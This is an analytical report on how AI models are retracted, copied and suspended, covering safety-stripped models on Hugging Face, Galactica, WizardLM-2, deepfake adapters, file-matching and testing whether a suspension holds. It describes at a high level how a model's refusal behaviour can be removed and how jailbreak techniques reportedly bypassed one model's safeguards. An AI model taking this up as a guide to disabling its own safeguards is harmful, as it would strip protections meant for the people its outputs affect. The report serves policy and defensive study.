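Defenders of these models argue that most people who download them have legitimate reasons. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool called Heretic for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that the process just "turns a model into an answering machine". He also claims that most of the demand comes from research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same dispute. Weidmann has an obvious interest in saying so, and a hub can't check his claim because it doesn't see what people do with the files. But even Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey who thinks free distribution creates obvious risks, accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate security flaws.

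Hugging Face can also point out that it used an open-weight model to investigate the July attack on its servers. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) presents this as a lesson for other security teams. It is a good argument for keeping open-weight models available, but a weaker one for hosting versions that others have altered to accept every request, because Hugging Face managed with the unaltered GLM-5.2.

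Removing an altered model may also achieve little while the original is still available. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the original GLM-5.3, done for Anthropic, in which simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. An attacker who cannot find an altered version can use one of those techniques, or download the original and run a tool like Heretic on it. Defenders can get past the safeguards just as easily, so they would lose little if the altered versions were removed, which weakens the case for hosting them.

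Woodward replies that determined criminals can strip a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is different from giving everyone the finished product. Kilcher's critics made much the same point about GPT-4chan. It is a good point, because a takedown mainly affects people who would not strip the safeguards themselves. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology quoted by 何, goes further and thinks the benefits of these models do not outweigh the risks, partly because nobody can control them after release.

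Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make the alterations possible, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn". In 2024 he and his colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request, and that removing this part made the model much more likely to comply. He would now like a compromise between models that their developers control completely and models with almost no limits left.

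The best compromise for a hub is probably the registered access that Oakden-Rayner suggested in 2022. Hugging Face has had a gating tool since then, but it leaves the uploader in charge of access, and someone who removed a model's safeguards is a poor choice to screen its users. Hugging Face's staff, or an outside body it trusts, would have to decide who gets the files. They could not do that quickly for 6,500 models, so they would have to start with the few that uploaders openly advertise for attacks, and disable those downloads during the review.

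## When developers retract their own models: Galactica and WizardLM-2

A developer can withdraw its own model without waiting for a hub to act. It can close the demo, the downloads or both, and that choice largely determines who loses access. In November 2022 Meta closed the public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientists, but left its weights online. In April 2024 a Microsoft research team deleted the weights of its WizardLM-2 models within hours of publishing them, but others had already copied them.

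### Galactica's three days online

Meta built Galactica to help scientists keep up with new research. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) describe training the model on 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from 48 million scientific papers. They hoped such models would replace search engines as the usual way to look up scientific knowledge by writing literature reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes on request. The largest of the five versions, with 120 billion parameters, solved 20.4% of a set of difficult mathematics problems. Google's PaLM, a general model more than four times its size, solved 8.8%.

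Galactica could also suggest citations. The team had marked every reference in the training papers, so a user could write a sentence, add the marker and let the model fill in a suitable paper. The model predicted a likely author and title from patterns in its weights rather than looking the paper up, and it sometimes attached a real scientist's name to a paper that nobody had written.

Meta opened the demo to the public on 15 November, and scientists soon found such errors. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* reports that the demo attributed made-up papers to real authors and filtered out whole categories of research. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, wrote that "in all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". Critics quoted in The Decoder's *Danger to science* worried that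 some errors were too subtle for readers to notice.

Meta closed the demo on 17 November. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, complained on Twitter that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it". A year later Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at the company, gave a calmer account in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). She said Galactica was a research project with a "low-key" release, and that people had wrongly expected a product they could use to write their papers. She said Meta had closed the demo so nobody would be misled into using it that way.

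But Meta had encouraged that expectation. Taylor and colleagues reported using Galactica to help write their own paper, including the abstract, and Meta had advertised that it could summarise research and write encyclopedia articles. The team warned on the model card that the model could produce false output, but a visitor to the demo might never have read it.

Closing the demo was a sensible response to this problem. The people most likely to be misled were those who typed a question into a website without knowing how such models work, and few of them would have downloaded the weights. The largest version takes up about 240 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, far more than an ordinary computer's memory can hold. Researchers who wanted to study the model could still get it. People could also easily use the largest version through a separate in-browser demo for another day, until a Hugging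 Face employee disabled it, according to the change log in Facebook's *galactica-120b* (2022).

The weights have stayed online since. In July 2026 anyone could still download the largest version from Meta's Hugging Face account, where Facebook's *GALACTICA 120 B* listed 701 downloads in the previous month. Azure AI's *facebook-galactica-125m* shows that Microsoft's cloud catalogue still included the smallest version that year.

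The retraction did much less to reduce false scientific writing in general. Two weeks after the demo closed, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also produced plausible fabrications and had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. Pineau said that Galactica had produced fewer fabrications than other models, although VentureBeat gives no figures to support this.

### WizardLM-2 and the missed test

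The WizardLM team worked at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. It made its largest new model, WizardLM-2 8x22B, by fine-tuning Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. In the team's own comparison, people liked the model's answers almost as much as those of a then-recent version of GPT-4.

The team published WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and deleted it from Hugging Face and GitHub a few hours later. In a tweet reproduced in Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024), it apologised and said that it had not released a model for months, did not know the company's new release process well, and had "accidentally missed" a required step, toxicity testing. It said it was completing the test "quickly" and, according to teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM-2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing*, promised to release the model again afterwards.

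Microsoft requires an internal Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication. According to an employee's account summarised in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024), the board tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks, such as producing violent or disturbing content. The WizardLM-2 team retracted its model because nobody had done this testing, and did not report finding anything dangerous in it.

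404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* found that several people downloaded the model in those few hours and uploaded it again to both sites. Microsoft declined to comment. It had little legal basis for demanding that the copies be removed, because the team had released WizardLM-2 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

The largest version of WizardLM-2 has 141 billion parameters, so most people could not run it themselves, but hosting companies could run it for them. OctoAI, which ran open-weight models for paying customers, set up WizardLM-2 almost as soon as it appeared and kept offering it after the retraction under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". The company noticed that the retraction had made the model more popular, because Reddit users were asking for a model they presumed was toxic.

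### What OctoAI's test found

OctoAI had the company Vijil run its own toxicity test. Vijil sent the model 9,900 prompts in nine categories, most of them chosen to provoke offensive replies, and used another AI model to judge the answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed in four categories, followed by two versions of the average.

| Category | Mixtral 8x22B, before fine-tuning | WizardLM-2 8x22B | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct |
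|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 75.6 | 96.5 | 95.4 |
| Profanity | 79.6 | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| Attacks on people's identity | 86.8 | 100 | 99.0 |
| Adversarial attacks | 100 | 96.0 | 100 |
| Average of all nine, as OctoAI published it | 89.46 | 98.33 | 92.93 |
| Average of all nine, recalculated | 89.46 | 98.33 | 98.49 |

WizardLM-2 was much less toxic than the model its developers had started from. It also seems to have been about level with Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an older model, which is reassuring because many people were already using that model. OctoAI's published averages show WizardLM-2 clearly ahead of the older model, but this seems to be a mistake. OctoAI's first two averages are simple means of the nine category scores, and the same calculation gives the older model 98.49, slightly more than WizardLM-2.

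But Vijil's test could not replace Microsoft's, because it measured offensive language and could miss a polite answer that helps someone do something dangerous. Only 50 of the prompts were adversarial attacks, and WizardLM-2 failed two of them. OctoAI was also already selling access to the model when it published these scores.

### What became of WizardLM-2

Microsoft appears never to have released WizardLM-2 again or published the result of the test. In June 2026 the developers' original Hugging Face account, *WizardLM*, had no public models. A newer account, *WizardLM Team*, has offered ten of the team's older models, but not WizardLM-2.

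An unofficial upload by alpindale, *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, was still on Hugging Face in July 2026, with 9,808 downloads in a month. That was 14 times as many as the largest Galactica model, which Meta had never removed. People probably downloaded WizardLM-2 more because they found it more useful, and Microsoft's retraction did not outweigh that.

Companies also kept selling access. ModelsLab's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2026) gives 20 February 2026 as the date the company added the model, almost two years after Microsoft withdrew it. In October 2026, OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* still listed it at $0.62 per million tokens. The last host to offer it through OpenRouter stopped on 18 November 2026, 31 months after the retraction. Hosts probably dropped it because newer models were better. Some hosts outside OpenRouter may still run it.

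Microsoft had withdrawn support for the model, but a customer could easily have missed this. OpenRouter and ModelsLab both described it as "Microsoft AI's most advanced Wizard model", repeating the team's advertising from the deleted page. DeepInfra's *WizardLM-2-7B* (2024) displayed Microsoft's logo beside a smaller version. Because Microsoft had deleted its original page rather than only disabling the downloads, the old link led to an error message instead of a warning.

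### Damage to projects that depended on the files

The team had apologised only for WizardLM-2, but its older models disappeared too. On 26 April 2024, ethanc8 noticed that every WizardLM model was gone and began collecting links to copies in *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models* (2024). Ethanc8 had not checked that the copies matched the originals and asked readers to use them with caution. A developer whose program downloaded one of these models at startup would have had to find another source or switch models.

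Hugging Face and Delangue expressed disappointment and sought a solution with Microsoft, according to teiss. At least one of the older models, the programming model WizardCoder, was back on Hugging Face by early June. Its users had therefore gone without the official version for several weeks because of a missed test on a different model.

Deleting a model can also disrupt work for people who have their own copy of the weights. In August 2024 the AI company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, from Hugging Face. Many people had the model, or others derived from it, saved as a single file. To load such a file, Diffusers, a popular program for running image generators, needed a description of how the model's parts fitted together. It looked this up on Runway's page, so loading failed once the page was gone. Dhruv Nair, a Diffusers developer, said that loading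 would still work for people who had Runway's files saved on their computer, and that others could point the program to a different copy.

Users were still running into the dead link in 2025. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, aki0327 thought the error was a problem with accepting the licence and asked Hugging Face to reset it. Another user suggested a community copy. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* showed 2.36 million downloads for that copy by November 2025. The deletion had therefore inconvenienced many people without ending the model's use.

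A developer can avoid much of this by retracting only the model that has the problem and leaving small configuration files online. People who build on somebody else's model should keep their own copy of everything the program needs, including those files. They should also record each file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents. If the original disappears, they can then check whether a stranger's copy is identical.

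### Later retractions

Microsoft retracted another model in September 2025, this time because of misuse. On 25 August it had released VibeVoice-TTS, which turns a script into up to 90 minutes of speech with up to four voices. In a notice dated 5 September in Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the company said it had found people using the model "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and had removed the code. It did not describe the misuse, but elsewhere on the page it warns about impersonation and fraud. The project was already offline by 4 September, when users made a backup, according to the timeline in GitHub's *VibeVoice* (2025).

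Microsoft at first promised to keep the project disabled "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible", a condition it could never have met once other people had the files. The current notice no longer includes this promise.

Microsoft did not remove everything. GitCode's *VibeVoice-TTS*, a copy of Microsoft's documentation, marks the larger version's weights as disabled but still links to a smaller version with 1.5 billion parameters. Someone also re-uploaded the larger version to Hugging Face, where it remained in August 2026. Its copied model card includes Microsoft's promise to "update this repository" if the team learns of problems, but Microsoft does not control that repository, so users who rely on the promise may never get a correction.

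Google chose a narrower closure in November 2025, after one of its open-weight Gemma models invented sexual assault allegations against US senator Marsha Blackburn and supported them with links to news articles that did not exist. *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her* (Nusca, 2025) reported the complaint. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website for trying out models, but kept it available to developers through the API. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model* (2025), the company said people who were not developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, a use it had never intended.

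In a letter to Google's chief executive, Blackburn (2025) rejected the claim that this reduced the risk enough, because people had downloaded Gemma more than 200 million times. Blackburn was right that the closure left those copies unchanged, and they could presumably still produce the same false story. But as with Galactica, the company had closed the channel where ordinary people were most likely to take the model's answers as fact. By April 2026 Google was offering a newer version in AI Studio, according to its announcement *Gemma 4*.

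A more recent case shows how quickly users can preserve a model. Microsoft released Mage-Flow, a set of image generators, on 22 July 2026, and the main version had disappeared from Hugging Face by about the end of the month. M-vdBerg then uploaded a saved copy, *Mage-Flow*, without giving a reason for the original's removal. The uploader warns that the copy comes with no support or safety review, and offers to take it down if a rights holder asks. The uploader also claims that the files are identical to Microsoft's, but the page has an unfilled placeholder in place of the original version number, so anyone who did not save the original would have to take the uploader's word for it.

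### Why testing should come before publication

A faster retraction of WizardLM-2 would hardly have helped Microsoft. Even if the team had noticed its mistake after 20 minutes, somebody with a fast server could already have finished a download, and one copy was enough to supply everyone else. Testing first would probably have delayed the release by days or weeks, but the team would then have published the weights only if the model passed, and would have had nothing to retract.

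The team published WizardLM-2 before checking its safety, which made a bad result likely whatever the check found. If the model was safe, as Vijil's scores tentatively suggest, the retraction needlessly disrupted users and left Microsoft without control of a good model, and if it was unsafe, the retraction came too late to prevent its use.

Microsoft already required testing before release, but it relied on researchers to remember the rule. A company can enforce such a rule by letting only its safety reviewers make files public on its hub account. The reviewers would then have to be available whenever a team wanted to publish, or researchers would have a strong incentive to use personal accounts.

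Tests before publication will still miss some problems. Meta had tested Galactica for toxicity and bias and knew that it invented facts, but underestimated how people would react to the demo. Microsoft discovered the misuse of VibeVoice only after releasing it. Developers can find more of these problems by first offering a model as a hosted service, which they can switch off, and publishing the weights if the trial goes well.

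When Meta released its next major language model, Llama, in February 2023, it took the weaker precaution of making researchers fill in a form before they could download the weights. LeCun blamed this requirement on the hostile reaction to Galactica. About a week after the release, somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan. The form let Meta choose who received the model, but every approved researcher got a complete copy, so a single leak was enough to defeat the restriction.

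## What happens once copies exist elsewhere

Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2 within hours of publishing it, but several people had already saved it and soon put it back online. Whether a withdrawn model reappears depends mainly on how many people downloaded it first and how willing they are to share it. Removing the original can still reduce use, because many people will not look for a copy or cannot run one.

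### How long copying takes

A model's file size is roughly its number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. The largest WizardLM-2 has 141 billion parameters, so at two bytes each it takes up 282 gigabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can download it in about 38 minutes. People often compress models to half a byte per parameter, which makes them somewhat less accurate but cuts the download time to about nine minutes.

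| File | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 141 billion parameters, two bytes each | 282 GB | 38 minutes | 6.3 hours |
| The same model, half a byte each | 71 GB | 9 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| 7 billion parameters, two bytes each | 14 GB | 2 minutes | 19 minutes |
| An adapter of 200 megabytes | 0.2 GB | 2 seconds | 16 seconds |

An adapter is a small file of extra numbers that lets an existing model do something new, such as draw a particular actress's face. Most of the models in disputes over deepfakes are adapters.

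The times in the table assume that the hub sends the file, and the user's disk stores it, at full speed. Downloads are often slower, but somebody with a fast connection still has time to copy any of these files while a hub's staff spend an hour discussing a complaint.

### How likely a public copy is

Suppose *n* people download a model before the hub closes access to it, and each independently re-uploads it with probability *p*. The probability that none of them re-uploads it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability that at least one public copy appears is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

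| Chance that each downloader re-uploads | 100 downloaders | 1,000 downloaders | 10,000 downloaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99% |
| 0.5% | 39% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

If one downloader in a thousand shares the model publicly, blocking downloads after the first 100 instead of the first 1,000 cuts the chance of a public copy from 63% to 10%. Acting quickly helps much less once a model is popular. GPT-4chan was downloaded more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face blocked it. At the same rate of sharing, the chance of a public copy would be 75%, and people did post copies elsewhere.

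The formula counts a copy as surviving even if another hub deletes it the next day. If other hubs quickly removed nine copies in ten, only a tenth of re-uploads would stay online. With 1,000 downloaders and a re-upload rate of 0.5%, the chance that at least one copy stayed online would then fall from over 99% to 39%.

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that people act independently. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, studied 23,947 image models that their makers advertised for purposes that hubs prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual images. One archive site linked to 3,820 copied files on Hugging Face, all uploaded by 424 accounts. A few committed archivists can make a copy almost certain. If one of 1,000 downloaders saves and shares everything and the rest share nothing, the average sharing rate is still 0.1%, but a copy appears every time instead of 63% of the time.

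Dependence between downloaders can also lower the chance of a re-upload. If downloaders belong to groups of ten that always make the same choice, 1,000 people make only 100 independent decisions, and the chance at a rate of 0.1% drops to 10%. Automated downloads inflate *n* because they never lead to a re-upload. The rate can also change, because news of a removal may persuade people to save a model they would otherwise have ignored.

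### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai removed models depicting real people in 2025. *Deepfakes on Demand* reports that the site's 100 most popular celebrity models averaged about 14,300 downloads each and the rest about 390. If one download in a thousand led to a re-upload, a typical popular model would almost certainly have a public copy elsewhere, while one of the others would have about a one-in-three chance of having one.

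Users had about a month's warning that Civitai was becoming stricter. On 23 April 2025, it banned several kinds of sexual content under pressure from payment processors. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, it also stopped users earning money from content depicting real people and made that content harder to find.

The next day, a large batch of Civitai models appeared on the archive site that Wang and colleagues studied. It made up almost half of the harmful models they dated to April across eight hubs. An automated import by the archive would explain such a jump better than thousands of uploaders moving there on the same day.

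The new rules did not satisfy the payment processor, which cut Civitai off. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that card payments were to stop on 23 May. The day before, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of every model and image based on a real person, including innocent ones and fan art of film characters. Civitai said it had to finish the removals that week to continue talks with new payment partners.

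By then, the archiving project on Discord was under way, and members of a Telegram group were urging one another to take as many models as they could. Maiberg (2025) reported in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* that Civitai had apparently closed access to many models sooner than the archivists expected. One archivist said "many thousands" of the models could not be backed up.

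The project continued, and by July it had hundreds of members and a program for uploading models to Hugging Face in batches. Wagner and Cetinic, two Zurich researchers who wrote *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), gave 404 Media a list of the models Civitai had deleted. 404 Media used it to trace the 5,000 or more re-uploads on Hugging Face.

Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so about a tenth of them had reappeared on that one hub. If each had been downloaded 430 times, the average in the Oxford data, there would have been about one re-upload for every 4,000 downloads. This estimate is rough because some models were far more popular than others and the archivists worked in bulk. 404 Media may also have missed some copies.

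The warning in April gave archivists time to organise, whereas the abrupt closure in May seems to have stopped them from saving thousands of models. A hub removing models because they are harmful should therefore disable downloads before announcing the decision. It can still give uploaders a few days' access to their own pages, as Civitai promised, since most of them probably have the original files. Advance notice is better when a hub is retiring a harmless model, because people who depend on the files can save them.

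The archivists soon had fewer sites to choose from. In July, Tensor.Art, another site for sharing image models, "temporarily" restricted sexual models and models of celebrities, also because of payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Hugging Face was slower to act, and Transformer found the re-uploaded models still online more than a week after 404 Media's report. In 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that the company had removed some deepfake tools after the earlier investigations but still hosted many others.

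The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* welcomed Civitai's ban and expected it to remove all 35,000 models in the study. Wagner and Cetinic point out that the ban would not remove copies people had already saved.

### The LLaMA leak and Meta's copyright notice

Two years earlier, a link to Meta's LLaMA weights, posted on 4chan in early March 2023, had set off a similar spread of copies. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, the package contained four models, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the models total about 236 gigabytes, which would take about half an hour to download at one gigabit per second.

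The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people downloading a file also send pieces of it to one another. No single company stores the file, so Meta could not ask one host to remove it. CyberScoop reported that there were soon several BitTorrent links to LLaMA, and that somebody had proposed adding one to Meta's own GitHub page.

Users also put LLaMA on GitHub and Hugging Face, where Meta could ask for its removal. In a copyright notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a project that helped people download the weights. Meta said most of the project's forks, which are linked copies made by other GitHub users, also infringed its copyright. GitHub had a record of these forks, and by the next day it had applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

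One complaint could take down hundreds of copies because GitHub knew how they were related. But the notice came more than two weeks after the leak and did not affect the BitTorrent links. In June, two US senators complained that LLaMA was available "to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

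### What file matching can find

When people save a model and upload it again from their own computers, the hub has no record connecting the copy to the original. It can search for identical files by comparing their checksums, or hashes. Civitai identified its models by SHA-256, a common type of checksum. Changing even one character of a file changes its checksum, so this search misses altered copies.

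Fingerprint matching works well against simple disguises, because renaming a file does not change its fingerprint. People who moved Civitai's models to Hugging Face gave them names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so nobody could find them by searching for a celebrity's name. Wagner and Cetinic's list included the fingerprint of every deleted model, and Hugging Face could have used such a list to find exact copies and block new ones. The archivists' website, by contrast, let users enter a deleted model's fingerprint to find a link to a working copy.

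Fingerprints can't identify a copy once the file has changed, even if the model works much as before. For example, compression might round a parameter of 0.7312 to 0.75, and fine-tuning might move it to 0.7309. Either process changes huge numbers of parameters, as does merging two models, so the new file's fingerprint has nothing in common with the old one. Even converting a file to another format or splitting it into parts changes the fingerprint, although the parameters stay the same.

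A hub could compare the parameters themselves. A lightly fine-tuned model's parameters usually stay close to the original's, and software can expand a compressed model to roughly its original values. But this requires much more computing than comparing two short codes. It would also flag legitimate models, because thousands of harmless derivatives may come from the same original. The method is better suited to withdrawing a base model and everything made from it than to finding copies of one harmful derivative.

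Neither method would recognise a replacement trained from scratch. *Deepfakes on Demand* found that a person could make an adapter for generating images of a particular person from as few as 20 photographs, in about 15 minutes, on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Blocking copies achieves little if a user can make another adapter that quickly, but it would achieve more for a large language model, which very few organisations could train again.

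Matching exact files would still catch many copies, because archivists often copy in bulk without changing anything. Judging by their file names, two of the Hugging Face repositories in Wang and colleagues' study held the same 9,982 files. About 80% of the repositories the archive used had a missing or empty description, which makes users less likely to notice and report them. After a few matches, Hugging Face could review the same account's other uploads. Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs also share the fingerprints of models they remove, so that other hubs are alerted when one bans a model.

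### Hosts that one hub cannot control

Hugging Face can delete files from its own site, but the archive may also link to copies on other hubs. The archive listed 8,318 harmful models, with an average of 1.84 sources each, and 997 of them had already been removed from Civitai. It has no published content policy or takedown procedure.

Other hubs copy models too. Wang and colleagues report that hubs had mirrored 41% of the harmful models in their study. Most of these copies are in the archive, which exists to collect models from other sites. Without it, the share is about 9%, though it varies greatly between the remaining hubs. SeaArt labelled 749 of its 806 harmful models as coming from Civitai, while the Chinese hub LiblibAI marked 387 of its 1,708 as copies without naming the source.

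A hub in another country may have different rules and may not have to follow an American company's decision. Four developers use this difference to protect their models from unauthorised copying. They add a long string of politically sensitive Chinese phrases to the model's description, so that a hub with strict political moderation may automatically remove copies. The phrases also make copies easy to find with a search engine.

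Inference companies, which run models on their own servers for customers, are a different kind of host. Wang and colleagues matched 3,928 of the harmful models to the catalogue of one such company, Runware, and two to that of another, SogniAI. The companies do not publish how often customers use each model, so outsiders cannot tell how much harm these services cause.

An inference company can switch a model off for all its customers. For a large model that few people can run at home, persuading these companies to stop offering it may reduce its use more than deleting another stored copy would. Hosting companies kept selling access to WizardLM-2, one such model, for more than two years after Microsoft withdrew it.

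### Whether making copies harder to find reduces use

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that taking down a model can still help once copies exist, rejecting the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument that it is pointless. The paper cites research on online piracy, in which removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11 to 14%. Determined users could still find the material, but others bought it legally when the free version became harder to find. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, so even a modest obstacle might stop some of them.

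The comparison with piracy is useful but imperfect. Someone who cannot find a pirated film can buy it, but someone who cannot find a model for undressing a classmate may give up or turn to another tool. The piracy research also measured the effect of removing links from search results, not of deleting files. The closest equivalent would be hiding the archive site from search engines, which could be effective because the copies on Hugging Face are hard to identify without an index.

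Image generators provide some evidence that users avoid extra work. Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2 of Stable Diffusion, although users could have fine-tuned the model to produce them. When Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai, they found only 186 sexual derivatives of version 2, compared with 37,075 of version 1 and 19,015 of a later version, SDXL. Other differences between the versions may have contributed. The result also doesn't show that people made fewer sexual images overall, because anyone who disliked version 2 could keep using version 1.

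A few skilled people can remove these obstacles for everyone else. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a 4chan board where users ask others to make sexual images of real people. In 41 days from late January 2026, they found 24,105 such images and videos. Most requesters lacked the skill to make the images themselves and relied on a small group of producers, one of whom made 780. Taking down a model might prevent a requester from using it, but a producer who already has a copy can keep supplying many people.

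The same study suggests that removals had not kept harmful models out of circulation. Users of the board had shared links to 1,451 sexual models, nearly all of them through a single archive. Of the models on that archive, 63% had been deleted from their original site at least once but were still available. This does not mean that 63% of all deleted models survive, because people are unlikely to share links to models that have disappeared completely.

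Civitai's ban also has a limited effect because producers can switch to other tools. About 56% of the images and videos on the 4chan board depicted people who were not celebrities. To make these, a producer may need only one photograph and a general image or video model, not an adapter trained on that person. Removing every celebrity adapter would leave those general models available.

None of these studies measured how often people used the same model before and after a takedown. The download counts in *Deepfakes on Demand* could serve as a baseline, but they end before Civitai's ban. Harmful models on the archive had an average of 23,023 recorded downloads, compared with 1,549 for those on Civitai. This difference does not necessarily mean that use rose after removal, because the archive may repeat download counts from the models' original pages.

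Wang and colleagues compare the number of new harmful models on Civitai before and after the April rule change. They counted 451 in April and 446 in May, so the new rules had almost no immediate effect on supply. But the comparison covers harmful models of every kind, not just those of real people, and doesn't measure how often people used them.

There is even less evidence about large language models, because none of these studies measured their use. Their size probably makes them harder to run than image models. Holding WizardLM-2's 282 gigabytes of parameters in memory would take twelve 24-gigabyte graphics cards, or three if the user compressed the model to half a byte per parameter. Most people would therefore have to rent machines or use an inference company. A small language model would fit on one card, so users who had the file could keep running it without anyone's help.

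## Checking that a suspension worked, and deciding when to reopen

A provider that switches off a hosted model can watch requests for it fail on its own servers, but the model may still be reachable by routes the provider has forgotten. To find those, it needs to list every way to reach the model and test access from outside. Before anything goes wrong, it should also decide what would justify reopening, because people under pressure tend to reopen too early or put the decision off.

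### List every route

When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Outlook Respawn named 13 places where customers could use it. They included Anthropic's API, three large clouds, Databricks, the Vercel AI Gateway and programming tools such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor. The list left out Anthropic's chat site and its Cowork product, which Anthropic mentioned when it announced the model's return.

Customers may not know all the ways their own systems reach a suspended model either. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check model names, aliases, routing rules, fallbacks and test environments for anything still pointing to the suspended models. It also warned about software that automatically adopts the newest model. A company with such software could have started using Fable 5 on launch day without anyone there choosing it.

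| Route | Where to look | How a missed route shows |
|---|---|---|
| Aliases | The server's list of model names | A request under an old name still gets an answer |
| Cloud platforms | Contracts, and each cloud's list of models by region | One region answers after the others refuse |
| Embedded products | Billing records and the makers' documentation | The model still works from a product's menu |
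| Automatic fallbacks | Customers' routing rules | Use jumps on one platform just after another closes |
| Tuned versions | Records of which base model each one came from | A tuned model works after its base model fails |
| Running jobs | The queues for training and bulk requests | New results appear after the closing time |
| Test environments | Staff and suppliers' accounts | Requests continue from accounts that nobody pays for |

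Aliases are the easiest to find, because the provider created them. Products that embed the model are harder to find, because the provider may know only the company that pays the bill. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a US government guide, recommends automatically updated inventories of software and suppliers' services. A list compiled by hand last year would probably omit several of the newest routes.

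### Close the routes together

The provider should close all the routes at the same time if it can. Suppose the insurance company's program automatically tries a second platform whenever the first one rejects a request. If the provider closes its own API at noon and a cloud company doesn't cut off access until the evening, the program will send the claim letters to the same model on the cloud in the meantime.

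Nelson and colleagues suggest authorising cloud companies in advance to contain certain kinds of incident automatically. A contract could similarly let a cloud company close a model as soon as it receives a verified message from the developer. Otherwise, the developer may spend the first hours of an incident looking for someone at the cloud company who can close the model.

The provider needs a separate switch to stop serving fine-tuned versions, and it also has to cancel bulk jobs. A job of 50,000 letters, submitted an hour before the closure, would keep running all night on a server that checks the model's name only when a job arrives.

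If the closure fails, the number of answered requests levels off above zero. The provider can also check whether any machine still has the weights loaded, which would reveal a route that its request counts don't cover.

### Test from outside

Outside testers found several gaps when xAI restricted its chatbot Grok in January 2026. People had been using Grok on the social network X to undress women and children in photographs. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported on 9 January that Grok was telling X users they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images, but that the standalone app still let people make pictures without one. TechSpot found that the change only stopped free users from making requests in public replies, and that they could still edit images on X's desktop site and in its mobile app.

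*Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that X announced stricter measures on 14 January. The next day, staff at The Verge could still use Grok to undress people in pictures (Matthews, 2026). Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics also used Grok's separate website to put a person from an uploaded photo in a bikini. Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain later tried photos of themselves and colleagues in ordinary clothes. *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs* (Gairola, 2026) reports that Grok still made sexualised images, even after users told it that the subject did not consent.

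These testers had no special access. xAI could have found the same gaps by asking a few people to try each website and app.

A provider's testers should use accounts they opened and paid for as ordinary customers, because staff accounts may have different permissions. They should try every route on the list from several countries, with both old and new accounts. They should also save the exact responses, because an answer may come from a replacement model and an error may come from a temporary fault unrelated to the suspension.

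One blocked request is weak evidence that a suspension worked. If 2% of requests still get through at random, 50 tests have a 36% chance of missing the problem (0.98^50), and 150 tests have a 5% chance. But gaps usually aren't random, so it is better to spread the tests widely than to repeat one many times. For example, if only the Tokyo servers still offer the model, 10,000 tests from London may never find it.

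### Look for copies and resale

If people could download the model, the provider should search the main hubs for copies on the first day and again over the following weeks, since archivists may take days to upload what they saved. It should also buy access from a few resellers and test which model they supply. An advertisement is weak evidence that a reseller offers the suspended model, because resellers often sell one model under another's name.

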